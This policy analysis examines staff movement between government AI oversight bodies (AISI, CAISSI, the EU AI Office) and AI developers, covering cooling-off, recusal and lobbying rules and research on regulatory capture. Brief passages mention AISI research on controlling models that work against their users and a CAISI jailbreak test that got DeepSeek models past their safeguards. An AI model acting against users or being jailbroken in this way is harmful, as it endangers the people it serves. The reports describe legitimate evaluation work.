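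He could also work on dangers that developers had not yet acted on. When AISI began research on controlling models that might work against their users, no developer had such controls, so his colleagues had to invent some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind.

Before joining, Irving assumed he was giving up technical safety research, since the work he valued seemed to fit better inside a developer. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on the narrow view he had at an AI lab. Some experiments do need a developer's resources, including full-scale training runs and complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks people at developers easily come to see this work as the important kind, through habit, shared preferences and some groupthink. This is a rare first-hand account of the outlook that Kwak's theory of cultural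 capture describes, from someone who brought a developer's view of what mattered into government and changed his mind once he was there.

Irving's account also bears on Gailmard and Patty's argument that experts will give up salary for influence over policy. AISI can't block the release of a model, but Irving found enough influence in advising ministers, other governments and developers. He also writes that AISI gained more freedom from the usual procedures because of its success.

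But Irving's experience is a poor guide to an ordinary evaluator's, because he joined near the top and wrote both pieces partly to recruit others. Even he is leaving after about two years. He cites family reasons for returning to California, where he will start a nonprofit for alignment research, and he plans to keep advising AISI.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

The European Commission relies mainly on permanent officials, who enter through EU-wide competitions and form one of the clearest surviving examples of a closed career service. It also employs contract agents, who do specified work for a limited time and have no right to a permanent post.

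Published staff figures for the AI Office differ because they cover different parts of it. Virkkunen told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Politis reports 71 people across the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. If a little over 40 of the 71 work on safety, about 30 work on regulation and compliance. The remaining 70 or so staff work elsewhere in the office, whose duties also include encouraging the development of AI in Europe, so 71 is a better measure of its capacity for oversight than 140. The two counts date from different months of 2026, so the estimates of 30 and 70 are approximate.

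Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has just over 40 people, so between 21 and 40 of them are specialists. AISI, which cannot issue fines, has at least two and a half times as many specialists.

The Commission plans to add about 40 contract agents to the two units during 2027, an increase of 56% if nobody leaves. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the plan depends on budgets that had not been settled, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so not all 40 will be able to test a model. The Commission hasn't decided how many of each to hire.

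For the technology posts, the Commission is looking for skills including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), forecasting and computer hardware. The people hired will investigate the world's most powerful AI companies, and EU employment law classes them as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks". Their contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six.

The Commission's hiring process reflects its own traditions more than the AI labour market. Candidates must be EU citizens, have a good command of two official EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test that the EU uses for all kinds of contract staff. They had until 8 September 2026 to express interest in jobs starting in 2027, so a researcher with an offer from a developer would have to wait months for one of these jobs.

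MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* reports that the Commission first looked for candidates inside the EU institutions and opened the post to outsiders only when it found nobody suitable. It then chose Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The failed internal search fits the earlier model, in which skills go out of date in a closed service, but one vacancy can't show how many capable people the institutions had or whether they wanted the job.

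Abate researches verification and control, including mathematical methods for proving that a system will stay within set limits even when chance affects its behaviour. He will support the office's scientific assessment and testing of general-purpose models (University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). By choosing an academic, the Commission gained scientific authority without hiring from a company it regulates. However, verifying a system mathematically takes different skills from drawing out a frontier model's hidden abilities, so Abate will need staff who can do the latter. He can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer.

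### How long people can stay

None of the three bodies appears to publish a turnover rate, so it is hard to test the claim that they lose staff quickly. The time limits on staff contracts allow a rough estimate. If everyone on a four-year limit stays for the full four years, a quarter of them leave each year. Rates estimated this way can go into the earlier formulas for frontier skill and institutional knowledge, with the same invented rates of decay and learning.

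| Longest stay | Leave each year | Frontier skill | Institutional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years (UK appointments without competition) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Four years (CAISSI appointments) | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Six years (EU contract agents) | 17% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On these assumptions, Britain's shortest contracts would give a team the most up-to-date skills but the least knowledge of its own past work. The table reflects only the contract terms, so actual turnover is higher where people leave early and lower where they move into longer-lasting posts, as some of AISI's recruits may do. It also counts every newcomer as fully skilled, which is more plausible for a researcher from a developer than for someone who has passed a general EU test.

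### What their work shows about skill

Published evaluations are better evidence of skill than job titles, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most. In one study, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. To measure this change, evaluators have to test many models in comparable ways over a long period. They also have to get close to the best performance from each model, or they could mistake their own failure to draw out its abilities for a gap between models.

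Outsiders' judgement also counts in AISI's favour. *Science* published AISI's study of how conversational AI persuades people. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. Those users know the field and could choose something else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. This is closer to the work that matters most, but their source is the government's own annual report.

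This record is less useful for judging independence. AISI can compare open and closed models without having to tell one company that its next product is dangerous. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models fall within AISI's field of work. Such a partnership may be necessary for good access, but it is another relationship that a harsh finding could damage.

CAISSI showed technical ability while it was still publishing. In September 2025, under its earlier name, CAISI, it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording prompts to get past a model's safeguards, its testers got the most secure DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because the models were free to download, and a harsh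 result suited a government that wanted American AI to win. A similar report on an American developer would have tested CAISI's independence more.

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge it by results. It can require a developer to hand over evidence that AISI and CAISI can only request. But its safety unit has at most about 40 technical specialists to check that evidence, and the recruits meant to reinforce them will not start before 2027.

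## Who has moved between AI oversight and AI companies, and with what effect?

The senior researchers who set up model testing for the American and British governments mostly came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the officials and advisers known to have moved from government to AI companies went to Anthropic.

The benefit to a company of such a hire depends on the person's previous job. A technical evaluator can build tests and knows how the government's own tests work. A policy official knows how ministers reach decisions and which former colleagues to call. A former prime minister is famous and knows other leaders. Each could also have favoured a company while in government. The evaluator could have overlooked a dangerous capability in a model, the official could have softened a proposal, and the politician could have decided not to legislate.

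| Person | Kind of role | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Technical | OpenAI, then nonprofit research | US AI Safety Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Technical | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | AISI, and next a nonprofit |
| Collin Burns | Technical | OpenAI, then Anthropic | CAISI, for a few days at most |
| James Lowe | Technical | DSIT | Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | Policy at OpenAI, technology chief at AISI | OpenAI | AISI |
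| Elizabeth Kelly | Policy | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Daisy McGregor | Policy | DSIT | Anthropic |
| Imran Shafi | Policy | DSIT | Nscale |
| Dean Ball | Policy | White House | OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford | Policy | Adviser to the British prime minister | Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | Politician | British prime minister | Anthropic |

Nobody in the table is known to have tested frontier models for a government and then joined a developer. Lowe, an engineer, comes closest. But the table covers only people prominent enough for a news story or an official notice, so less senior evaluators could be leaving for developers regularly without anyone outside noticing.

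### From developers into government

Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 as head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Between OpenAI and the institute, he founded a research nonprofit and launched the testing project that became METR, an independent evaluator.

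The department named four other leaders the same day. Their official biographies list jobs in government, universities and nonprofits, but none at a frontier developer. One, the political scientist Rob Reich, was on public service leave from Stanford, so he could return to a job that didn't depend on any company the institute tested.

Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, not on building models, before she became AISI's chief technology officer in 2023. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made her his AI adviser, and she was to split her time between his office and AISI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The government said she would help Britain prepare for the effects of AI and use it for economic growth. She would therefore help run the body that tests developers' models while advising a prime minister who was counting on their technology.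 This is a much milder form of the conflict at Japan's old nuclear regulator. Her double role could also have helped AISI by giving it a direct way to bring a worrying result to the prime minister.

### Officials who joined AI companies

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. While she led it, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

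Anthropic, one of the two companies she dealt with, later hired her. But the agreements gave the government access to unreleased models, which is what a strict regulator would want, and OpenAI signed one too. She also left after a new president had put the institute's future in doubt, which would be reason enough to leave. Her background was in White House economic policy, so Anthropic probably did not hire her to test models.

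The British government publishes the conditions it sets when some of its officials leave. The list that DSIT published for 2025 has six names, and three of the six went to AI companies. (Nscale, which hired Shafi, builds data centres for AI.)

| | Last day in government | New job | Ban on lobbying | Ban on contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Daisy McGregor**, deputy director for international AI policy | 28 February 2025 | External affairs at Anthropic, from 18 March 2025 | One year, on policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular | Three months |
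| **Imran Shafi**, director for AI opportunities and AI policy | 1 June 2025 | Chief strategy officer at Nscale, start date unconfirmed | One year | None |
| **James Lowe**, head of AI engineering | 1 December 2025 | Technical staff at Anthropic, from 2 December 2025 | None | None |

DSIT told all three not to use privileged information. While still in government, they also had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve their new employer. For two years they must check the rules before taking another job. McGregor and Shafi had to withdraw from live policy discussions immediately, but Lowe's entry has no such condition.

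McGregor's lobbying ban has a large exception. It allowed her to work on every part of a memorandum that the government signed with Anthropic in February 2025, the month she left, and to help develop ideas for more joint projects. The published decision does not record whether she had worked on the memorandum.

Lowe started at Anthropic the day after he left the government. His old title suggests that he built software for the government, and nothing in his entry connects him with AISI or with testing developers' models. An engineer also has less reason to lobby than a policy official. DSIT seems to have reasoned this way, because the longest lobbying ban on its list, two years, went to an official who left to run communications for the charity One Small Thing. A lobbying ban guards against misuse of contacts, but an engineer is more likely to take away technical knowledge. The only restriction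 on Lowe's use of that knowledge was the standard instruction about privileged information.

DSIT may also have written some of these conditions in a hurry. The entry for an official who joined Universities UK, which represents universities, still contains the placeholder "Insert Company Name".

### A prime minister and three policy advisers

Rishi Sunak set up AISI and hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Two years later he became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for anything he did in office. ACOBA relied on the Cabinet Office's statement that he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had never met the company one to one (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity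 he and his wife had founded.

The lack of decisions about Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prime minister seldom makes decisions about a single AI company. He does decide how strictly to regulate all of them, and light regulation helps each one. ACOBA acknowledged that some of his policies could seem to benefit a company like Anthropic.

For two years after leaving office, until July 2026, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He could give Anthropic only general advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. He had already been out of office for 14 months when ACOBA made its decision, so the limits had only about ten months left.

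Matt Clifford advised Starmer on AI before Leung did, and joined Anthropic in 2026 as managing director of international affairs. He also chaired ARIA, a public agency with £800 million to spend on high-risk research. He first planned to keep that post and stand aside only from matters involving Anthropic. After criticism, he said he would resign but stay for six months as interim chair. He denied that anyone had asked him to go. These details come from a campaigner's opinion piece, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke*, which also explains why a narrow recusal would not have been enough. ARIA's chair sees confidential information about British start-ups, and Anthropic had already bought at least four start-ups that year, so nobody could know in advance which of ARIA's companies would later involve Anthropic.

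Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new policy team, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. Before he worked on the plan or joined OpenAI, Ball opposed a central government regulator for AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly because industry could capture such a regulator without any corruption. He also expected pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors.

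OpenAI's offer can't have influenced opinions that Ball had already published. But companies can influence officials by regularly hiring people who argued for light regulation, because ambitious officials will notice which opinions lead to good jobs. One hire is not enough to show such a pattern, and companies also hire people who want more regulation.

In a similar case in California, Tino Cuéllar co-led the working group that advised the state on frontier AI. In January 2026 he became a trustee of the trust that appoints some of the directors of Anthropic, which develops frontier AI. According to Anthropic, he has since left the trust to join the company.

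### The director who lasted less than a week

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI (now CAISSI), but he was out within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and had worked on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024.

Accounts differ on what happened. The Commerce Department told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. It had picked another scientist, Chris Fall (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, according to a correction at the end.

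The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday (quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, later wrote that the center's director "was hired and then fired within days". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Post also reported that the White House acted once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* states as fact that he was removed because of his ties to Anthropic.

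The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, who made the decision and why. The Post's version is more plausible, because it explains the sudden change and the department's does not. Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". None of the accounts suggests that Burns had done anything wrong or lacked the skill for the job.

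The objection the Post reported looks more like hostility to Anthropic than concern about conflicts of interest. It was to Anthropic alone, although he had also worked at OpenAI, where the same worry would apply. A government could have a good reason not to let someone straight from Anthropic judge the company's models, but it could have had him recuse himself from those cases.

The case also affects recruitment. There are only a few frontier developers to recruit from. Anyone who has worked at Anthropic now has reason to doubt they could keep a senior job at the US center, and an expert at another developer might wonder what would happen if that company came into conflict with the White House.

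### CAISSI without a permanent director

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He resigned in July 2026, three months after his appointment. Quartz (2026) reported that the government gave no reason. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But when the Commerce Department announced the appointment in April, it called Fall the "next Director" and described him as the leader needed to keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models.

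The acting director is Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who became head of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks of Fall's departure, but still hadn't in early November. MeriTalk reported when Fall left that Representative Jay Obernolte wants to make the center a permanent part of NIST by law.

By then the center had also stopped publishing its evaluations. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports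 while the government carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers. American companies had also learned about security flaws in Chinese models from these results. The center had evaluated one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as recently as May.

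Budd addressed his letter to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, and only copied in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who is formally responsible for the center. This fits an October report by the news site The Information, relayed by Reuters, that Lutnick had invited both officials six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, to help manage the center. The three officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

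Some people think this could help the center, because staff closer to the president might get more attention and money. Critics worry that politicians will alter or suppress its findings, including to please technology companies.

### Industry capture or political control?

The events at CAISSI don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires deliberate action by the industry. Nobody has published evidence that a developer asked for the pause, and OpenAI wanted a stronger center. American developers may benefit if the center keeps bad results secret, but they have also lost official reports that showed their models beating Chinese ones.

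The evidence of political control is much stronger. The White House reportedly removed a director, stopped the reports and is bringing senior staff under its own officials. There is a good reason to withhold some reports, since a detailed account of how well a model can hack might help attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding everything the center might publish, and it doesn't explain what happened to Burns.

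Political control could still lead to capture. If a few people in the White House decide what the center tests and publishes, a developer has to persuade only them, and evaluators without secure tenure can't easily resist. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" among its reasons for doubting that the government can oversee AI risks. The clearest sign of capture would be gentler treatment for favoured companies, but outsiders can't check for that while the test results are secret.

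### How experts ranked the industry's methods

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic early attempt to find out how AI companies influence policy. It draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Thirteen were with people working in or on the United States, and four with people from European or British organisations. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

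| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, mostly by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, a form of cultural capture | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

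The revolving door was not in the top six, so experts can have named it in no more than six interviews. Two experts thought it wasn't yet a major problem, but others said it was already common in Congress, where AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former staff. One expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Two experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI developer Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

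Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or missing rules than about rules that keep out competitors, which came up in only three interviews.

This ranking records expert opinion in early 2024. A count of experts who mention a channel doesn't measure how much that channel changes policy, and Wei and colleagues recruited some of their experts through people they knew. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was then enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so AI companies had hardly any regulators to hire. Several experts expected the revolving door to grow once there were more. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts had no ties to the industry and no wish to work in it after government.

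*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a well-known article that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had ties to companies that were not disclosed in the article. Governments that rely on academics for independent advice about AI may therefore be getting some of that advice from people with ties to the industry.

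In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits for 27 known patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 examples. The most common were attempts to shape the public narrative, such as by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and ways of getting around existing laws. They also found revolving-door cases. However, their counts depend on what reporters chose to cover, which often includes lobbying slogans but might miss a lenient evaluation that never became public.

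### A tool of influence or a way to spread expertise?

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that has also criticised moves in banking, has kept a public tracker of former Biden officials in the AI industry since August 2026 (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). The group argues that hiring former officials helps AI companies get what they want, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts" (Dardari, 2026, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*).

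Emery and Faccio's findings on federal contractors support the claim about contracts, and AI developers also sell to governments. Evidence from other regulators on whether officials are lenient while in office is more mixed. A tracker of former Biden officials is also limited because those officials lost power in January 2025 and can now help a company only through their contacts and knowledge.

Defenders reply that such moves spread expertise. When Christiano joined the US institute, Bruce Reed, a senior White House official, said that bringing in experts from industry, science and civil society was one of the government's best ways to manage AI. Wei and colleagues also accept that industry can give regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

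This is a good defence of moves like Christiano's and Irving's, because governments needed people who could test frontier models and had very few. It works less well for moves from government to AI companies. A former official can teach a developer what governments worry about and might make it more careful, and American financial firms did become less risky after they hired former regulators. But McGregor took a job in external affairs and Clifford took one in international affairs, and such jobs are valuable largely for dealing with governments. Lowe's technical job fits the argument better, although it took an engineer from a government that is short of them.

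### No study of changed decisions

No published study appears to link any of these moves to a change in an AI evaluation, a test report or a regulatory decision. The named cases show who went where, and sometimes on what terms, but not what these people would have decided if no AI company had been hiring.

There are also far too few decisions for the method that worked best elsewhere. Patent examiners granted about 63% of applications overall, and roughly ten percentage points more when the applicant's law firm later hired them. Suppose that AI evaluators passed models at the same rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need about

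(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.10² ≈ 337

evaluations of future employers' models, and as many again of other companies' models. AISI has tested a little over 30 models. It also reports what a model can do instead of simply passing or failing it, so a researcher would first have to decide what a lenient report looks like. In the United States, nobody outside the government can even begin to count, because the center has published no evaluations since the pause in June.

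## Do cooling-off, recusal and divestment rules work, and what do they cost?

James Lowe could join Anthropic the day after he left the British government because the UK's rules don't automatically bar civil servants from joining any particular employer. American law doesn't either, apart from narrow exceptions for people such as senior bank examiners and officials who handle very large contracts. Most cooling-off rules limit whom a former official may contact rather than where she may work. Recusal and divestment apply while she is still in office.

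### What American law forbids

The main federal law on former officials is 18 U.S.C. § 207, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. It restricts when they may contact the government on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence it. A former official may never do this about a specific case in which she participated personally and substantially. For two years after leaving, she also may not do it about cases that were pending under her official responsibility in her last year, even if she didn't work on them.

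These two bans apply to technical staff at every level. A government test of one company's model would probably count as a specific case, but the company's next model would probably be a new case. The permanent ban may therefore only stop a former evaluator from arguing about a model that will soon be obsolete.

Senior staff also face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency about any official business. An employee counts as senior if her basic pay is at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. In 2026 that threshold is $197,220, excluding the supplement for working in an expensive city. Ordinary evaluators at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) probably earn less, so the ban wouldn't apply to them.

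Higher government pay could change that. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) made level I of the same scale the default maximum for posts that agencies classify as critical. Paying AI specialists near that maximum would narrow the pay gap with industry, but would probably also bring them under the one-year ban.

Employees whom a company lends to an agency under a federal exchange programme are subject to the one-year ban regardless of their pay. For a year, they also may not help anyone deal with that agency over a contract.

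These restrictions don't stop a former evaluator from advising a developer behind the scenes, as Doran Fink could after he moved from the FDA to Moderna. They also let former evaluators contact the agency solely to provide scientific or technical information, under procedures the agency accepts. That exception is sensible for most regulators, but nearly everything a developer wants to tell an AI evaluator is technical, including why it thinks a bad result is wrong.

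The Justice Department enforces section 207. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

The rule for senior bank examiners is stricter because it bans the job itself. Congress created it in 2004, and the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) explains how the banking agencies would apply it. At the Fed, anyone who had continuing, lead responsibility for examining a particular bank during at least two of her last twelve months may not take pay from that bank or its parent company for a year after she leaves. The penalties in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) include a fine of up to $250,000 and removal from the industry for up to five years. The Fed's chair can waive the ban in individual cases.

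The examiner can join any other bank immediately. She can also join a consulting firm that serves the bank she examined, as long as she doesn't work directly on that bank's business. Junior examiners were free to go anywhere, but in 2016 the Fed extended the ban to more of the senior people on its examination teams, including deputies (ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016)).

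### The British and European rules

Britain applies its Business Appointment Rules case by case. A civil servant whose new job might raise concerns applies for approval, and the government can attach conditions or make her wait, usually for no more than two years after she leaves. Her own department decides most cases. In October 2025 the government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) and split its work between the Civil Service Commission, which handles the most senior officials, and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who handles former ministers.

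Breaking the rules is not a crime, and ACOBA could do little more than publish its advice and criticise people who ignored it. The government now expects former ministers who seriously break the rules to give up their severance pay, but this penalty does not deter evaluators because it applies only to former ministers.

Departments also have wide discretion. DSIT put no limit on lobbying by Lowe, an engineer. It was stricter with David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, who left a month after Lowe to become a consultant. Knott may not lobby for his new employers for six months, and for two years he must apply again before each new consulting project. DSIT was probably stricter with him partly because he was more senior and partly because a consultant's future clients are unknown.

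In the EU, Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires former officials to tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job counts as approved. The article also applies to contract agents, so the AI Office could stop one of its technology specialists from joining a developer. Former staff are harder to discipline. The Commission can withhold part of a retired official's pension, but a researcher who stayed for two years would have little pension to lose.

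| | Ordinary technical specialist | Senior official |
|---|---|---|
| **US, section 207** | May not contact the government about her past cases | Also may not contact her old agency on any official business for a year |
| **US bank examiners** | No job ban unless she leads the examination of a bank | May not work for that bank for a year |
| **UK** | Her department decides whether to set conditions | The Civil Service Commission handles the most senior cases |
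| **EU, Article 16** | The institution can forbid a related job for two years | Also, as a rule, may not lobby former colleagues on her past work for a year |

### Do the limits make officials stricter?

Economists can use the salary threshold in section 207 to see how much officials care about these limits before they leave government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied about 22 million yearly federal pay records from 2004 to 2021, in which most people appear many times. They compared the actual number of employees at each salary with an estimate of what it would have been without the threshold. They found employees clustering just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC. Those who stayed below it gave up about $6,400 a year.

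The paper estimates that 49% of staff at these agencies responded this way. But the method can detect the response only among people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold, and just 2.2% of federal employees earned above it.

SEC staff were exempt from the one-year ban until 2013, and they clustered below the pay threshold only after the exemption ended, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of the pay scale. After the change, SEC lawyers above the threshold increased their enforcement activity compared with those below it. A general push for tougher enforcement can't explain this difference, but a push that mainly involved senior lawyers could.

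Insurance commissioners who were leaving for industry jobs also became stricter after twelve states tightened their laws on later employment. Both findings fit the rent-seeking hypothesis and are the best reason to think that limits on later jobs can reduce leniency.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) found a weaker effect on electricity prices, which state commissioners regulate. It compared states that adopted revolving-door laws between 1960 and 1996 with states that had not yet done so. Prices for industrial customers were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after a law, but the difference then disappeared. Residential and commercial prices didn't clearly change.

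Law and Long suggest that utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, or that rising costs eventually forced prices up. They also point out that large industrial customers could still hire former commissioners. The temporary fall may therefore reflect these customers gaining influence as utilities lost it, rather than commissioners becoming more independent.

### Who applies, and how long they stay

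The same study followed 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Their average time in office was 6.6 years, but those whose state barred them from later working on their old cases served about 3.2 years less than the others. The rule may encourage commissioners to leave sooner, because each extra year in office adds to the cases they can't work on afterward.

These commissioners were also about 40 percentage points less likely to move to the private sector. That is a very large effect, since only 36% of the whole group made that move, and Law and Long warn that the sample is small. The laws could have kept commissioners out of industry or attracted people who had no interest in working there.

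Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated both effects of section 207 with a model of federal careers:

| Change to the one-year ban | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Falls by 0.5% | Falls by 0.13% |
| Abolish it | Rises by 1.7% | Rises by 0.2% |

These estimates changed between drafts, so they are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In April 2023, a conference summary of an earlier draft put the fall in leniency from a two-year ban at 2%, four times the October figure, and reported the clustering at 13 agencies rather than October's 33. The estimated effect on recruitment is tiny in both versions, but it is an average over a workforce in which AI developers compete for few people.

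The model also shows why the effects are so small, which is that people can avoid the ban by turning down a raise. In its simplest form, the largest share of her salary that an official would give up to stay below the threshold is

λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is the value of the outside job relative to the government job, τ is the share of that value the ban would destroy, r is the discount rate, and μ is the yearly growth in her pay. As an invented example, suppose λ is 5%, θ is 2, τ is 2% and r − μ is 4%. She would then give up 5% of her salary, or about $9,900 at the 2026 threshold. If the outside job were worth four times her government job, she would give up twice as much.

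An AI body might therefore keep its best evaluators but fail to persuade them to become managers. Federal employees who stayed just below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* finds that congressional staff did something similar after a 2007 law imposed a one-year contact ban on those earning at least 75% of a member's salary.

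A ban on the job itself would cost recruits much more than a ban on contact. In the earlier example, an evaluator could earn $180,000 in government or $600,000 at a developer. If a rule kept her out of every developer for a year, and her best alternative paid $180,000, she would lose $420,000. To offset this over a three-year stay, the agency would have to pay her an extra $140,000 a year. A rule like the one for bank examiners, which barred her only from the developer whose tests she had led, would cost her far less because she could join a competitor, but it would leave her with a reason to please that competitor.

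None of these studies counted how many people decided not to apply. Law and Long mention a report that several lawyers left New York's government after the state passed a law in 1987, but that is an anecdote about people who already worked there.

### Recusal when there are only five developers

*18 USC 208* makes it a crime for a federal official to take a substantial part in a matter in which she has a financial interest. The interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation she is negotiating with for a job count as her own. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), she must stand aside if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests, unless a waiver or exemption applies. *§ 2635.601* of the Code of Federal Regulations extends recusal to officials looking for outside work. New officials must normally stand aside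 for a year from cases involving their last employer.

A large agency can give such cases to someone else. An AI body has fewer people and fewer companies to assign them to. If it spends equal time on five developers and one is off limits to an evaluator, she loses

1/5 = 20%

of her possible work. If that developer releases more models than the others, she loses more. The length of her appointment also matters, because the conflicts come mostly at the beginning and the end:

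| Evaluator's conflicts | Share of her work lost |
|---|---|
| One developer for her whole stay | 20% |
| Former employer, for the first year of a two-year stay | 10% |
| The same, plus two possible employers in her last six months | 20% |
| The same conflicts during a four-year stay | 10% |

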